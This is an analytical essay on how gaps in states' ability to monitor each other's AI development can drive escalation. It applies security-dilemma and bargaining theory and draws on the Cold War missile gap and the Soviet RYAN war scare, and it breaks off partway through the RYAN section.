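# Unequal monitoring capabilities between rivals as a driver of AI escalation

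## What states can see of each other's AI, and how gaps in sight cause fear

States that compete over a military technology try to watch each other. During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union used satellites, radar and spies to count each other's missiles and bombers, and they argued for decades over how far either could trust its count. The United States and China, the two leading powers in artificial intelligence (AI), now similarly want to know how advanced the other's AI is, how much computing power the other has and what it will do with the results. They do not see each other equally well. A monitoring gap exists when one of two rivals has a better view of the other's capabilities and activities.

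The usual worry about such gaps is that a state with a poor view of its rival will mistake harmless activity for a threat and respond by racing ahead, by sabotage or by war. There are also credible arguments that seeing less can be safer, since a government may not be alarmed by progress it cannot see, and a clearer view may reveal more to fear or a better target. Most of the theory on both sides comes from political scientists writing about navies, nuclear missiles and the outbreak of the First World War.

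### What there is to know, and how to find out

An AI model is the product of a training run, a long computation on specialised chips, most of which sit in large data centres. A state trying to judge a rival's AI would naturally start with how many chips the rival has, how good they are, where they are and how much electricity they draw. These facts give a rough estimate of the rival's compute, the computing power available for training and running AI. It is harder to tell whether the chips are training a new model or answering customers' queries, and whether the rival's researchers have found an algorithm that gets more out of the same hardware. It is also harder to tell whether the rival's companies have internal models, which they have built and may be using but have not released, and how much of all this reaches the armed forces.

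States can learn something about each other's AI from open sources. Companies publish research and announce data centres, and anyone can test a model once it is on sale. Trade records show where chips went, unless they were smuggled. Satellites can photograph a data centre with its cooling plant and power lines, but not the computation inside it. Arms controllers call satellites, signals interception and other tools that need no cooperation from the other side "national technical means". To learn about algorithms and internal models, a state mostly needs spies or hackers. If the rival consents, it could also use on-site inspections or attestation, a tamper-evident record of what a chip or data centre has done. Such access could in principle settle some of the hardest questions.

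The easy methods mostly show hardware, which is only a proxy for AI capability. *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), a guest commentary in the online magazine AI Frontiers, argues that chips, compute and data centres are an unreliable guide on their own, and that new algorithms, new model architectures and more efficient ways of learning from data may matter as much. It cites R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek that surprised senior American officials in January 2025. The commentary also proposes tracking talent and energy. This is sensible, but it gives states more ambiguous signs to weigh.

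In AI, spies who can see a laboratory's progress can often copy its work too, so the laboratory's government cannot easily tell monitoring from theft. For this reason, AI Frontiers argues that espionage is unlikely to stabilize a rivalry over AI and may make it worse.

### Three kinds of gap

One state may see less than its rival because the rival is more closed. According to AI Frontiers, China had the easier task of monitoring its rival in 2025, because security at American laboratories was lax, while Chinese firms had close ties to a government with few limits on domestic counterintelligence. Yet leading Chinese companies were also releasing open models, which foreign analysts can download and examine. A country's political openness can therefore differ from the openness of its AI models, as it also does when a company in an open political system keeps its best model private.

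A second kind of gap comes from effort and skill in collecting intelligence. When Japan attacked Russia in 1904, it knew far more about Russia than Russia knew about Japan. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the American political scientist James Fearon attributes much of this to Japan's superior intelligence service, which had given the Japanese military a clear picture of Russian strengths and weaknesses in Northeast Asia. Secrecy probably widened the gap, since the Japanese army may have concealed its abilities. Of the European powers, only Britain, Japan's recent ally, had a good idea of them.

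The third kind of gap can exist between two states that have the same information, because one interprets it better. Robert Jervis gives an example in *War and Misperception* (1988). Soon after Hitler took power, Robert Vansittart, the senior official at the British Foreign Office, concluded that Germany would rearm as fast as it could to overturn the existing order. Britain's military departments generally disagreed. Vansittart was right and credited his insight into the Germans, but Jervis doubts that he reasoned better or had more evidence than the people who were wrong. A state can therefore have a real advantage in interpretation that nobody can identify until it is too late to use.

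AI makes this third gap wider than it was for older weapons. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, point out that nobody can count AI like planes or missiles, and that measurements of what it can do are imprecise and often inaccurate. They expect different governments to reach different conclusions about its effect on the balance of power. They also warn that one side may enter a confrontation without knowing that the other has already hacked its systems, and so be unaware that the gap exists.

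### The security dilemma and the spiral

States often cannot make themselves safer without making other states less safe, a problem known as the security dilemma. Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, illustrates it with the British navy before 1914. Britain needed a large fleet to protect its shipping, but the same ships could seize German colonies and stop German trade, whatever the British intended.

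Making a rival less secure is not bad in itself, because it may deter him. *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*, an essay that describes military competition in AI as a "security dilemma" rather than an "arms race", takes this point from another political scientist, Charles Glaser. Trouble starts when the rival reacts, which can lead to the sequence Jervis called the spiral model. Glaser's *The Security Dilemma Revisited* treats the security dilemma as the model's rational foundation, because two states that want only safety can still drive each other into hostility. Van Evera, in *Three Types of Spirals*, defines a spiral as any conflict process that feeds itself, and says Jervis's 1976 book on misperception never spelled out the elements of a spiral.

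The 1978 article comes closer to doing so. It describes a peaceful state that arms to protect itself and assumes its rival knows it is peaceful. The rival can see the arms but not the intention, so it arms out of fear. The first state thinks only an aggressor could object to purely defensive weapons, so it takes the rival's response as proof of hostility and arms further. Jervis found this reasoning in a 1949 Senate hearing on the treaty that created NATO. Secretary of State Dean Acheson said that any nation which thought the treaty threatened it should remember that "The guilty flee when no man pursueth".

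The rival in this story already sees the weapons, so a sharper picture of them would not calm him. He needs evidence of their purpose. Jervis puts great weight on whether offensive and defensive moves look different. Where they do, peaceful states can recognise each other, an aggressor gives warning by buying offensive weapons, and both sides can agree to ban the weapons most useful for attack. He thought nuclear missiles on submarines came close to being recognisably defensive. They were probably too inaccurate to destroy many military targets, and they were not the main weapon against other submarines, so one side could build more of them without threatening the other's. A land-based missile, by contrast, could be aimed at a city in retaliation or at the rival's missiles in a first strike.

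Diplomats between the world wars disagreed over whether the distinction between offensive and defensive weapons made sense. The Spaniard Salvador de Madariaga said it depended on which end of the weapon one was looking at. The British Foreign Secretary, John Simon, replied that some weapons clearly belonged to one category or the other, even if no exact line divided them.

AI has fewer clear cases. *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* compares it to electricity or the internal combustion engine, a technology for every industry that armies also use. The same chips can run a shopping assistant or help plan cyberattacks. AI Frontiers imagines American officials who see China stockpiling advanced chips and conclude that it is surging ahead, when the chips are for a nationwide cloud service. That would be a false positive. It would be a false negative if American spies failed to notice a powerful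 new architecture. Rivals may also get less warning. Jervis assumed that a state almost always needs a fair amount of time to acquire offensive weapons and cannot hide the purchase. This probably holds for building a large data centre, but it is much less obvious for switching an existing one from commercial work to a crash programme.

Jervis combined this distinction with a second question, whether attack or defence has the advantage, to describe four possible worlds. In the one he called "doubly dangerous", attack has the advantage and nobody can tell an attacker's preparations from a defender's. AI meets the second condition fairly well, but whether it meets the first is unsettled. Rendall and colleagues cite analysts who fear that AI could find an enemy's submarines and mobile missile launchers, but they also cite Fearon, who expects countermeasures to defeat such efforts.

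Jervis argues that if each side would hold back provided the other did, inspection relieves the immediate worry and gives warning of later dangers, though even a perfect system cannot guarantee that a peaceful rival will stay peaceful. A state can also try to prove its good intentions by making concessions. *Breaking out of the Security Dilemma* (Montgomery, 2006) finds that a state can do this without endangering itself only when offence and defence look different and neither has the advantage. A country with general-purpose data centres does not meet the first condition, because the same centres can serve both offence and defence.

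The spiral model is also a poor guide to a rival who is aggressive. Britain in the 1930s treated Hitler as a man with limited grievances, and its restraint helped bring on disaster. Jervis (1968), in *Hypotheses on Misperception*, observed that Cold War scholars who believed in spirals and those who believed in deterrence disagreed about what the Soviet Union wanted, but not much about general theory. Like missile counts in the Cold War, chip counts will not settle what China or the United States wants.

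### Seeing what one expects

When evidence is thin, people rely more on what they already expect. The first hypothesis in Jervis's 1968 article is that decision-makers fit incoming information into the theories they already hold, especially when the information is ambiguous or their confidence is high. His second is that they usually err by holding on to an established view for too long. He draws on an experiment in which the psychologists Jerome Bruner and Leo Postman showed people playing cards with the colours of the suits reversed. The subjects took longer to recognise these cards than normal ones, and at first sometimes mistook them for normal cards.

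Jervis argues that it is not irrational to interpret evidence to fit existing beliefs, because facts mean little without a theory and a government that revised its view of a rival with every report would be helpless. Churchill was right about the Nazis, he says, but was no more open-minded than Chamberlain, since both men fitted each ambiguous piece of news into what they already believed.

The SAASS Comps Prep Wiki's student notes on the 1976 book describe another bias, the tendency to see other people's actions as more centralised, planned and coordinated than they are. In AI, this bias might lead an American analyst to infer an order from Beijing when three Chinese companies buy chips in the same month, even though each company was only afraid of running out.

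It is hard to establish how often such errors have caused wars. Jervis warns that a state's intentions may remain unknowable even with every archive open. He adds that scholars study conflicts more than peaceful relationships, so nobody really knows whether states at peace see each other more accurately. Wars have followed both overestimates and underestimates of hostility, and wars can also start without any misperception.

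### Why rivals do not simply tell each other

If ignorance is dangerous, two governments that fear a needless war could just exchange the facts. Fearon takes up this objection, arguing that because war destroys things both sides value, there should be some settlement that both prefer to fighting. Anyone explaining war therefore has to show what stops them from finding it.

He gives an example in which two states dispute $100 and a war would cost each of them $20. If each thinks it has an even chance of winning, war is worth $30 to each ($50 less the cost), and any split that gives both at least $30 beats fighting. If both are certain of victory, war is worth $80 to each, and no division of $100 can give both of them that much. In this example, no deal is possible once the two sides' estimates of their own chances add up to more than 1.4.

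Sharing information would make the estimates agree again. But each state wants a good bargain, so it has reason to exaggerate its strength to win concessions, or to hide it to protect a plan of attack. Fearon shows that in ordinary diplomacy a rival therefore learns nothing from a mere announcement, because weak and strong states alike would make any announcement that could encourage caution. In July 1914 Russian ministers told Germany that Russia would not stand by if Austria moved against Serbia. The German Secretary of State had already predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg", and the warnings had little effect.

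The Russo-Japanese War of 1904 shows the same problem. Russian leaders were almost sure they would win, while the Japanese chief of staff put Japan's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked at once. Japan could not talk the Russians out of their view, because they would have had no reason to believe it, and explaining how it planned to win would have ruined the plan. The case does not fit easily with the idea that poor information causes fear, because Russia was badly informed but complacent and refused to compromise, while Japan was well informed and attacked. Jervis puts more weight on Japan's deteriorating military position, which would have been a reason to fight soon even if both sides had had equal intelligence.

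States have motives to misrepresent their AI. According to AI Frontiers, a government that fears sabotage will probably understate its progress, perhaps with a disinformation campaign. A rival that knows this will discount reassuring reports, including true ones.

Better monitoring would ease this problem, but it would do much less for the other main cause of war on Fearon's list, the commitment problem, in which both sides understand the situation perfectly but neither can trust the other to keep a bargain once power has shifted. The forum post *Will Competition Over Advanced AI Lead to War* applies both mechanisms to a race for AI far beyond human ability and treats the commitment problem as the more serious. If that is right, two states could see everything in each other's laboratories and still have a reason to fight. Fearon also criticizes the spiral model, arguing that mutual suspicion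 and growing arsenals do not by themselves explain why an insecure state attacks when it could bargain.

### A worked example

An example with invented figures shows when poor monitoring should lead to aggression. Suppose a government believes there is a 5% chance that its rival is running a secret crash programme to gain a decisive lead in AI. Its intelligence service either raises an alarm or stays silent. A good service detects a real programme 80% of the time and raises a false alarm about a harmless rival 5% of the time. For a poor service, the rates are 60% and 30%.

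Out of 1,000 such rivals, 50 have a programme and 950 do not. The sharp observer raises 40 correct alarms and 47.5 false ones, so the probability that an alarm is correct is 40/87.5, or about 46%. The poor observer raises 30 correct alarms and 285 false ones, so that probability is only about 9.5%. The absence of an alarm is also more informative for the sharp observer, since it lowers the probability of a programme from 5% to about 1.1%, compared with 2.9% for the poor observer.

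Let *p* be the probability that a rival has a programme, and let *R* be the harm from missing a real threat divided by the harm from a false attack. The expected harm is *p* × *R* from waiting and 1 − *p* from attacking, so attacking looks better when *p* exceeds 1/(1 + *R*). This calculation favours attacking because it assumes that an attack on a real programme succeeds and does no harm. The threshold is 20% at *R* = 4, about 4.8% at *R* = 20, and about 2% at *R* = 50.

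| | Sharp observer | Poor observer |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of a programme after an alarm | about 46% | about 9.5% |
| Probability of a programme after silence | about 1.1% | about 2.9% |
| Harmless rivals attacked at *R* = 4 | 5% | none |
| Harmless rivals attacked at *R* = 20 | 5% | 30% |
| Harmless rivals attacked at *R* = 50 | 5% | all |

At *R* = 4 the poor observer never attacks, because its alarms are too unreliable to act on. The sharp observer does attack, and sometimes hits a harmless rival. Poor monitoring does reduce aggression here, but the poor observer also misses every real programme. It starts to act on its alarms when *R* passes 9.5, and at *R* = 20 it attacks six times as many harmless rivals as the sharp observer. Above about 33 it attacks even without an alarm, because the absence of an alarm from a poor monitoring system is weak evidence that a rival is harmless.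 The sharp observer does not reach that point until *R* is about 90. With suspicion this low, poor monitoring leads to aggression only when a government thinks that missing a threat would be very harmful.

However, even poor monitoring can restrain a frightened state. At *R* = 20, a government with no intelligence would have only its original 5% estimate to go on, which is just over the threshold, so it would attack every rival. A government with poor monitoring would at least spare 70% of the harmless ones.

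The rival's incentives change as well. At *R* = 20, having no programme cuts its risk of attack from 80% to 5% if it faces the sharp observer, but only from 60% to 30% if it faces the poor one. At *R* = 50, the poor observer attacks in either case, so restraint makes the rival no safer and it might as well build the programme.

The starting suspicion matters as much as the possible losses, and the biases do harm by raising it. If the poor observer starts at 20%, an alarm raises its suspicion to 33%, and it attacks at *R* = 4, which it never did when it started with less suspicion.

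*R* depends largely on how vulnerable a state judges itself to be. Jervis compares Britain and Austria after the Napoleonic Wars. Britain, protected by the sea, could wait until an aggressor had shown his intentions. Austria had strong neighbours and could not wait, so it claimed a right to interfere early in other states' affairs. Jervis also recalls the American dispute over a crash programme for the hydrogen bomb. Advocates of the programme thought catastrophe "all but certain" if the Soviet Union got the bomb first, while opponents thought the country had a margin of safety.

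People who expect AI to give its first owner lasting dominance put *R* very high. AI Frontiers describes the harm from a missed breakthrough as existential. Rendall and colleagues give two reasons for a lower figure. Many policymakers are likely to dismiss AI that far outstrips human beings as science fiction, and both leading powers have nuclear weapons, which makes a mistaken attack extremely dangerous. They do not find this wholly reassuring, since the United States accepted a risk of nuclear war over the missiles in Cuba. *R* also depends on the method of attack. A mistaken cyberattack on a training run would normally do far less harm than a mistaken missile strike on a data centre, so *R* is higher for the same level of fear. A government that would never bomb a data centre on a suspicion of 9.5% might well launch a cyberattack at that level of suspicion.

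## The missile gap, 1957 to 1962

In August 1957 the Soviet Union announced that it had tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), a rocket that could carry a nuclear warhead to the United States. In October it launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. For the next four years many Americans believed in a "missile gap", a large Soviet lead in ICBMs. But the United States was ahead by 1961, and probably as early as 1959, according to Bird and Bird's *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, a collection of studies published by the CIA.

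The Soviet Union could learn far more about US weapons programmes than the United States could learn about Soviet ones. American analysts assumed that Soviet planners could estimate US weapons programmes fairly accurately from open sources. The Soviet Union barred Westerners from most of its territory, and for most of the 1950s Western intelligence had no spies with access to its missile programmes.

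### The bomber gap

The first overestimate concerned aircraft. At an air display in July 1955, American attachés counted 28 long-range Bison bombers flying past. Air Force Intelligence assumed that the Soviets had built about twice as many as they flew, and raised its forecasts sharply. The CIA's *The Riddle Inside the Enigma* attributes the count to a deception in which the same ten aircraft apparently flew past in different formations. The journalist Fred Kaplan, in a chapter that Bird and Bird reprint, says that nobody has confirmed this theory. The 1956 National Intelligence Estimate, a joint forecast by the CIA, the State Department and the armed services, predicted that the Soviets would have as many as 500 intercontinental bombers within four or five years, but they built fewer than 100 Bisons.

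The first strong sign of the error came in July 1956, when the U-2, the CIA's high-altitude spy plane, photographed nine Soviet bomber bases. The Air Force had claimed that almost 100 Bison bombers were in service, but the pictures showed none, according to a history on the C&E Museum's website. CIA economists under Edward Proctor then studied the tail numbers of Bisons photographed near their Moscow factory and found numbers ending in 10 to 14, 20 to 24 and 30 to 34, but never 15 to 19 or 25 to 29. The factory was evidently building in batches of five, not ten as the Air Force had assumed. The Air Force replied that the sample was too small.

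By Kaplan's account, Sputnik ended this dispute. American targeting studies had suggested that Moscow would need about 500 bombers to destroy the targets it was assumed to want to hit. Once missiles seemed to be the Soviet priority, Air Force Intelligence could keep its assumption about Soviet aims. Kaplan writes that it "essentially changed 'bombers' to 'ICBMs'" and kept the figure of 500. The president's son, who worked in the White House, recorded in *Memorandum From John Eisenhower to Goodpaster* that the forecast for 1959 fell from 250–450 heavy bombers in one year's estimate to 100–150 in the next.

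Kaplan relied heavily on interviews for this story, and the number may have had more than one origin. Still, the story fits Jervis's point that people interpret thin evidence through their existing beliefs. The analysts had been wrong about what the Soviets were building, but few of them took this as a reason to doubt their view of Soviet intentions.

### The estimates

The early American estimates of Soviet missile numbers described what Soviet industry could produce. In *The Soviet ICBM Program* (CIA, December 1957), the intelligence agencies expected the Soviets to have up to ten prototype ICBMs ready between mid-1958 and mid-1959. They thought the Soviets could have 100 about a year later, and 500 within two or three years of the first ten. The next estimate, *Soviet Capabilities in Guided Missiles and Space Vehicles* (August 1958, since published by the State Department's Office of the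 Historian), put the 500 in 1961 or 1962. In it, the agencies acknowledged that they had no direct evidence of preparations to produce or deploy ICBMs, and said in a footnote that they had "selected arbitrarily" the figures of 100 and 500 to give some measure of capacity.

US intelligence agencies disagreed about what Moscow would probably build in *Soviet Capabilities for Strategic Attack Through Mid-1964*, completed in February 1960. The majority thought the Soviets wanted enough missiles to deter an attack, or to strike first if one seemed imminent. The Air Force's intelligence chief thought they wanted "decisive military superiority" and so would build far more. In August, the agencies presented three competing projections of the Soviet programme instead of a single forecast in *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack Through Mid-1965*. *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long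 Range Attack* (1961), a memorandum for the CIA's head of analysis, compares what each projection implied for mid-1961.

| Soviet ICBMs on launchers | Mid-1961 | Mid-1962 | Mid-1963 |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 1960, majority | 140–200 | 250–350 | 350–450 |
| February 1960, Air Force | 185 | 385 | 640 |
| August 1960, CIA | 150 | | 400 |
| August 1960, Air Force | 200 | | 700 |
| August 1960, Army and Navy | 50 | | 200 |
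| June 1961, majority | 50–100 | 100–200 | 150–300 |
| June 1961, Air Force | at least 120 | 300 | 550 |
| June 1961, Army and Navy | "a few" | 50–100 | 100–200 |
| September 1961, majority | 10–25 (in September) | | 75–125 |
| September 1961, Air Force | about 50 | about 100 | about 250 |
| Launchers actually deployed | 4 | 38 | 91 |

The last row comes from American analysis later in the 1960s. That analysis appears in a once-secret study by the CIA officers Leonard Parkinson and Logan Potter, which Bird and Bird also reprint. The majority's February 1960 forecast for mid-1961 was 35 to 50 times too high.

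The Army and Navy made the most accurate estimates, but hardly anyone believed them. A small Soviet force would have weakened the Air Force's case for thousands of missiles and left more money for the other services. The head of naval intelligence had also refused for years to believe that the Soviets had exploded an atomic bomb. Yet the Army's intelligence chief made a good argument in his dissent to the August 1960 estimate. He said that much of the direct evidence was negative, and that his colleagues overestimated the Soviet force because they dismissed this evidence as insufficient.

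### Searching for missiles that did not exist

American radar could follow Soviet test flights, and by the summer of 1958 it had detected only six ICBM tests. Pedlow and Welzenbach report in the CIA's history of the U-2 (1992) that the Soviets launched no ICBMs from their test range between 29 May 1958 and 17 February 1959, because the programme had run into trouble. During this pause Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, claimed to have a missile that could carry a five-megaton warhead 8,000 miles. On 5 February 1959, twelve days before testing resumed, he announced that his country had "organized the mass production of intercontinental ballistic missiles". CIA analysts had followed the tests closely, but in June they accepted the claim about mass production as fact.

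Thomas Lanphier, an executive at the company that made the American Atlas missile, saw that six Soviet tests were too few to support the estimate of 100 missiles by 1959 or 1960. He concluded that the CIA was hiding tests, and in August 1958 he and Senator Stuart Symington took this claim to Allen Dulles, the agency's director. An inquiry found no hidden tests. Lanphier's sources had probably counted tests of shorter-range missiles, which the same radar in Turkey could detect. Dulles's staff took several more months to conclude that the mismatch arose because the estimate was wrong.

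Aerial photography might have helped sooner, but Eisenhower used it sparingly. Moscow had rejected his 1955 offer of mutual overflight and protested at the U-2 flights, and he still hoped for an arms control agreement. At the height of the controversy he halted the flights for sixteen months, from March 1958 to July 1959 by the Cold War Museum's dates. The flights he did allow covered only part of the railway network that the Soviets would have needed to move such large missiles. On 1 May 1960 Gary Powers set out to photograph, among other places, Plesetsk and Yur'ya in the north, where the CIA suspected there were launch sites. The Soviets shot him down before he got there, and the overflights ended. Parkinson and Potter think his pictures would have cast doubt on the basis of the estimates.

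So much of the Soviet Union was unphotographed that both sides of the American debate could explain why nobody had found any missiles. Intelligence officers at Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran America's bombers and long-range missiles, said in briefings that Soviet ICBMs were hidden in barn silos and medieval monasteries. Roland Inlow at the CIA calculated that a force of 500 missiles would need many factories and up to 500,000 construction workers, and concluded that somebody should have noticed them. By April 1960 an official working group had reviewed about 95 suspected locations and confirmed only one, the test range. The Air Force was still not persuaded, and attributed the lack of evidence to poor intelligence collection or good concealment.

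Secrecy about American intelligence made the alarm worse at home. Congress did not know about the U-2, so senators could not tell why Eisenhower was calm, and many thought him deluded. After 1958 the CIA stopped sending its estimates to contractors such as the RAND Corporation, whose strategists then relied on Air Force figures. These strategists thought they were being cautious when they tested their conclusions against an attack by only 150 or 250 missiles, unaware that Army and Navy analysts expected the Soviets to have only 50 by mid-1961.

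### What Corona changed

In August 1960, on the fourteenth attempt, the CIA's Corona satellite programme returned usable film of the Soviet Union. That one mission covered more of the country than all 24 U-2 flights had. The pictures were less sharp, but analysts could now see whole regions. A mission in December photographed an ICBM site for the first time. In the spring of 1961 Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel spying for the CIA and the British, reported that Khrushchev's missile force was mostly a bluff.

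On 6 September General Charles Cabell, the CIA's acting director, sent a paper for Kennedy, *Memorandum from Gen. Cabell to Gen. Taylor, September 61* (1961), which called the current estimate of 50 to 100 launchers "probably too high". *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961) formally revised the estimate to 10 to 25 on 21 September. The agencies then had good photographic coverage of just over half of the areas where ICBMs were most likely to be. The photographs had also shown them what a Soviet launch site looked like, so finding no site in a well-covered area was now informative, which corresponds to the absence of an alarm in the worked example above.

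The analysts could also explain why there were so few missiles. The first Soviet ICBM was enormous, and its crews could not keep it fuelled for long. In about 1958 Soviet leaders had apparently decided to deploy only a handful and wait for a better model. American analysts had no way to know of this decision. They had seen the tests continue and reasonably expected the missile to follow in large numbers.

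*Why policy makers should beware claims of new 'arms races'*, in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, quotes former RAND analyst Daniel Ellsberg as saying that the 1961 estimate put the number of Soviet ICBMs at exactly four. The declassified text does not give that figure, which comes from a later count. The agencies' September 1961 estimate was still somewhat too high, but their forecast of 75 to 125 for mid-1963 included the actual number, 91.

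### The cost of the error

After Sputnik, fear of a missile gap led the United States to begin or accelerate about a dozen strategic weapons programmes at once. The Bulletin argues that this hastened an age in which a president has only minutes to respond to a warning of attack.

But the fear did not lead to an American attack, or apparently bring one close. Eisenhower deserves some of the credit, because when the missile scare began he had an aide find out what had become of the bomber gap, and the answer made him sceptical of the new claims. Overestimating Soviet strength probably also discouraged an attack. A government that thinks its rival is already strong has good reason to build more weapons and little reason to start a war it expects to lose. A government with poor information about its rival is more likely to attack preventively when it imagines a threat that is still weak enough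 to destroy.

The United States kept building up its missile force after it had corrected the error. Roswell Gilpatric, Kennedy's deputy secretary of defence, told the broadcaster WGBH that he and Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, knew by February or March 1961 that the gap was in America's favour. He may have misremembered the date, since the official estimate stayed high until September. Kennedy asked Congress for more missiles that March, and his administration continued to expand the force after the estimate fell. By 1967 the United States had 1,000 Minuteman ICBMs and 41 submarines built to carry Polaris missiles.

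Politics explains part of this. Kennedy had campaigned on the missile gap, and the Air Force and its allies in Congress wanted far more than 1,000 Minutemen. Desmond Ball's *Politics and Force Levels* (1980) treats the final number largely as the result of bargaining among them. The Air Force's reasoning could also justify almost any number of American missiles, because more Soviet missiles meant more targets to hit and more American losses to allow for.

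Washington also faced uncertainty that Corona could not remove, because satellites could photograph only what the Soviets had started to build, while Washington was buying weapons for years further ahead. The September 1961 estimate cut the number of existing launchers, but analysts still believed that Moscow wanted several hundred and could add 100 or even 150 a year from about 1963. McNamara said in 1967 that the United States would not have built so large an arsenal if it had known what the Soviets were planning. He also thought that the Soviet build-up was partly a reaction to the American one, much as the spiral model predicts. Hedging against a larger Soviet force was not absurd, since a later estimate from the Office of the Historian puts Soviet launchers at 205 to 235 by mid-1964.

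### Telling Moscow

Khrushchev had been using his supposed missile strength to press the Western powers to accept new terms for Berlin. Cabell told Kennedy that Moscow had less strength behind its foreign policy than it had implied. The administration decided to let the Soviets know that it was aware of this.

On 21 October 1961 Gilpatric spoke to business leaders at Hot Springs, Virginia. Time's *Our Real Strength* reported that Kennedy and the State Department had approved the text. According to Realtime 1960s' *Kennedy Spokesman Anyone Who Attacks U.S. Will Be Destroyed*, Gilpatric said that the Iron Curtain was "not so impenetrable" that Americans had to take Soviet boasts at face value. He added that an enemy who provoked American nuclear retaliation would be committing "an act of self-destruction". In a later interview, *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age; Interview with Roswell Gilpatric,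 1986* (American Archive of Public Broadcasting), he linked the speech to Berlin and to discussions among the NATO allies.

Moscow had always been able to see much of America's arsenal, but in 1961 it lost the protection of its own secrecy. As long as Washington overestimated the Soviet force, a few missiles could provide some of the deterrence of several hundred. Better intelligence also made a surprise attack on those missiles easier to imagine. In early September Carl Kaysen, a White House aide, sent the president's military adviser a study of a small nuclear first strike, for use if the Berlin crisis led to war. The plan depended on Soviet forces being few and poorly prepared, so nobody could have made a strong case for it when the official estimate was 200 missiles. Kennedy did not adopt it.

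### Did the exposure lead to Cuba?

In May 1962, seven months after the speech, Khrushchev proposed putting nuclear missiles in Cuba. Roger Hilsman, who then ran the State Department's intelligence bureau, connected the two events in *To Move a Nation* (1967), arguing that Khrushchev had always known he was behind but was alarmed to learn that the Americans knew it too. Ellsberg accepted some of the blame in *The Roswell Gilpatric Speech, 1961*, an extract from his 2017 memoir, where he writes of "greasing the skids" towards the crisis.

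This is plausible because the deployment would have roughly doubled the number of Soviet land-based missiles that could strike the United States. The Soviets planned about 40 launchers in Cuba, when they had 38 for ICBMs at home. The September 1961 estimate credited them with 250 to 300 launchers for medium-range missiles, which could reach Europe or Japan from Soviet territory but not the United States. From Cuba, the same missiles could hit American cities. Deploying them there would also have been much quicker than waiting for new ICBMs. Graham Allison's *Essence of Decision* (1971) concluded that an attempt to repair the missile balance was the most convincing explanation it considered.

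In his memoirs, Khrushchev gave a different main reason, which was to protect Fidel Castro's government. The United States had tried to overthrow it at the Bay of Pigs in April 1961 and was still trying to undermine it with sabotage. Khrushchev acknowledged that the missiles would also have helped to even the balance of power. John Lewis Gaddis, in *We Now Know* (1997), largely accepts that saving the Cuban revolution came first. The usual objection is that Soviet troops and short-range weapons could have deterred an invasion without missiles aimed at Washington. Other historians point to the American missiles that had just become operational in Turkey, which gave Khrushchev both a grievance and a precedent. Berlin may also have mattered. Gilpatric told WGBH, in *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age*, that he saw the Cuban missiles as an important tactical step that would complicate American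 policy in Berlin and NATO, and had never regarded them as a major strategic move.

More than one of these motives could have contributed to the decision. Gilpatric's speech is probably the weakest part of Hilsman's argument. Four days after the September estimate, the columnist Joseph Alsop had published its main finding in the Washington Post, with a new maximum of "well under 50" Soviet ICBMs. Khrushchev could therefore have learned that his bluff had failed before Gilpatric spoke. The speech made the finding official and added a threat, so it is hard to separate the effect of the exposure from that of the threat. Khrushchev might have responded differently to a private message that the Americans now had a good count, together with some assurance about Cuba or Turkey.

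The better-supported claim is that the exposure of Soviet weakness, however it came about, gave Khrushchev one more reason to want a quick remedy. If so, poor American intelligence cost a great deal of money and helped drive the missile buildup in both countries, while the later improvement in that intelligence contributed to the Cuban missile crisis. Better intelligence eased American fears without doing anything to offset the Soviet weakness it had revealed.

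It also did not help American analysts foresee how the Soviets would respond. In an estimate of 19 September 1962, which Alpha History quotes, they judged that the military build-up in Cuba was mainly meant to protect Castro and that ballistic missiles were unlikely. The first missiles had already arrived, and a U-2 photographed them on 14 October.

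## The Soviet search for signs of attack, 1981 to 1983

During the missile gap years, the United States feared Soviet weapons it could not see. By the early 1980s, the Soviet Union could monitor American weapons fairly well, but its leaders worried that an American president might decide to launch a surprise nuclear attack, and satellite photographs could not reveal such a decision. The KGB, the Soviet security and intelligence service, told its officers abroad to look for the preparations that the decision would require.

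This search became known as Operation RYAN, after the Russian words for "nuclear missile attack". *The Soviet "War Scare"* (1990), a secret review by the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, reports that by mid-1981 the KGB had told its officers worldwide to watch for signs of a first strike. Many Soviet commanders had lived through Germany's surprise invasion in June 1941, which gave them a strong reason to fear missing a warning. Planned American missiles gave them another reason. *The War Scare That Wasn't*, by the historian Simon Miles, reports that Soviet officials expected two of these missiles, the MX and the Trident D-5, to be accurate enough to destroy most of their arsenal before they could use it. A third, the Pershing II, was due in West Germany at the end of 1983 and would shorten their warning time.

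### What the officers looked for

In February 1983 the KGB sent some of its foreign posts a first list of signs to watch for. A longer KGB list from the following year, *Indicators to Recognize Adversarial Preparations for a Surprise Nuclear Missile Attack* (1984), survives in East German files. A few of its entries would have been alarming in themselves, such as American bombers flying patrols with nuclear weapons on board, but many describe things that happen all the time in a large country.

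| Sign of attack in the KGB's list | Ordinary event that could produce it |
|---|---|
| Many official cars parked at the White House | A budget dispute |
| Officials working in the evenings and on Sundays | A crisis anywhere in the world |
| Former presidents arriving in Washington | A state funeral |
| Officials suddenly leaving a dinner together | A late vote in Congress |
| A mass campaign for blood donors | A shortage in the hospitals |
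| The largest museums closing | Repairs |
| Mass slaughter of livestock | Drought |
| New military codes | Routine security |

The list often refers to more cars, guards or supplies "than usual", but it gives no figure for what is usual. An officer who had just arrived in Washington could not have known whether forty cars outside the White House was a lot.

In its list, the KGB sometimes treated innocent explanations as possible cover for war preparations. It warned that museums might close "under the pretext of repair work", and that NATO might hold troops at high readiness under the pretext of an exercise. Elsewhere in the list, it told officers to ignore unusual activity at NATO headquarters if a large staff exercise was the cause. An exercise could therefore be a reason for calm or a cover for war, depending on which entry the officer applied. The Soviet Union had itself used exercises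 as cover when it moved troops into Czechoslovakia in 1968.

Even if each sign of attack rarely appeared for harmless reasons, several could appear in the same week. The Wilson Center's *Forecasting Nuclear War* puts the number of indicators at 292. Suppose each had a 2% chance of appearing in a given week for some harmless reason, independently of the others. About six would appear in an average week, and a week with none would come roughly once in seven years.

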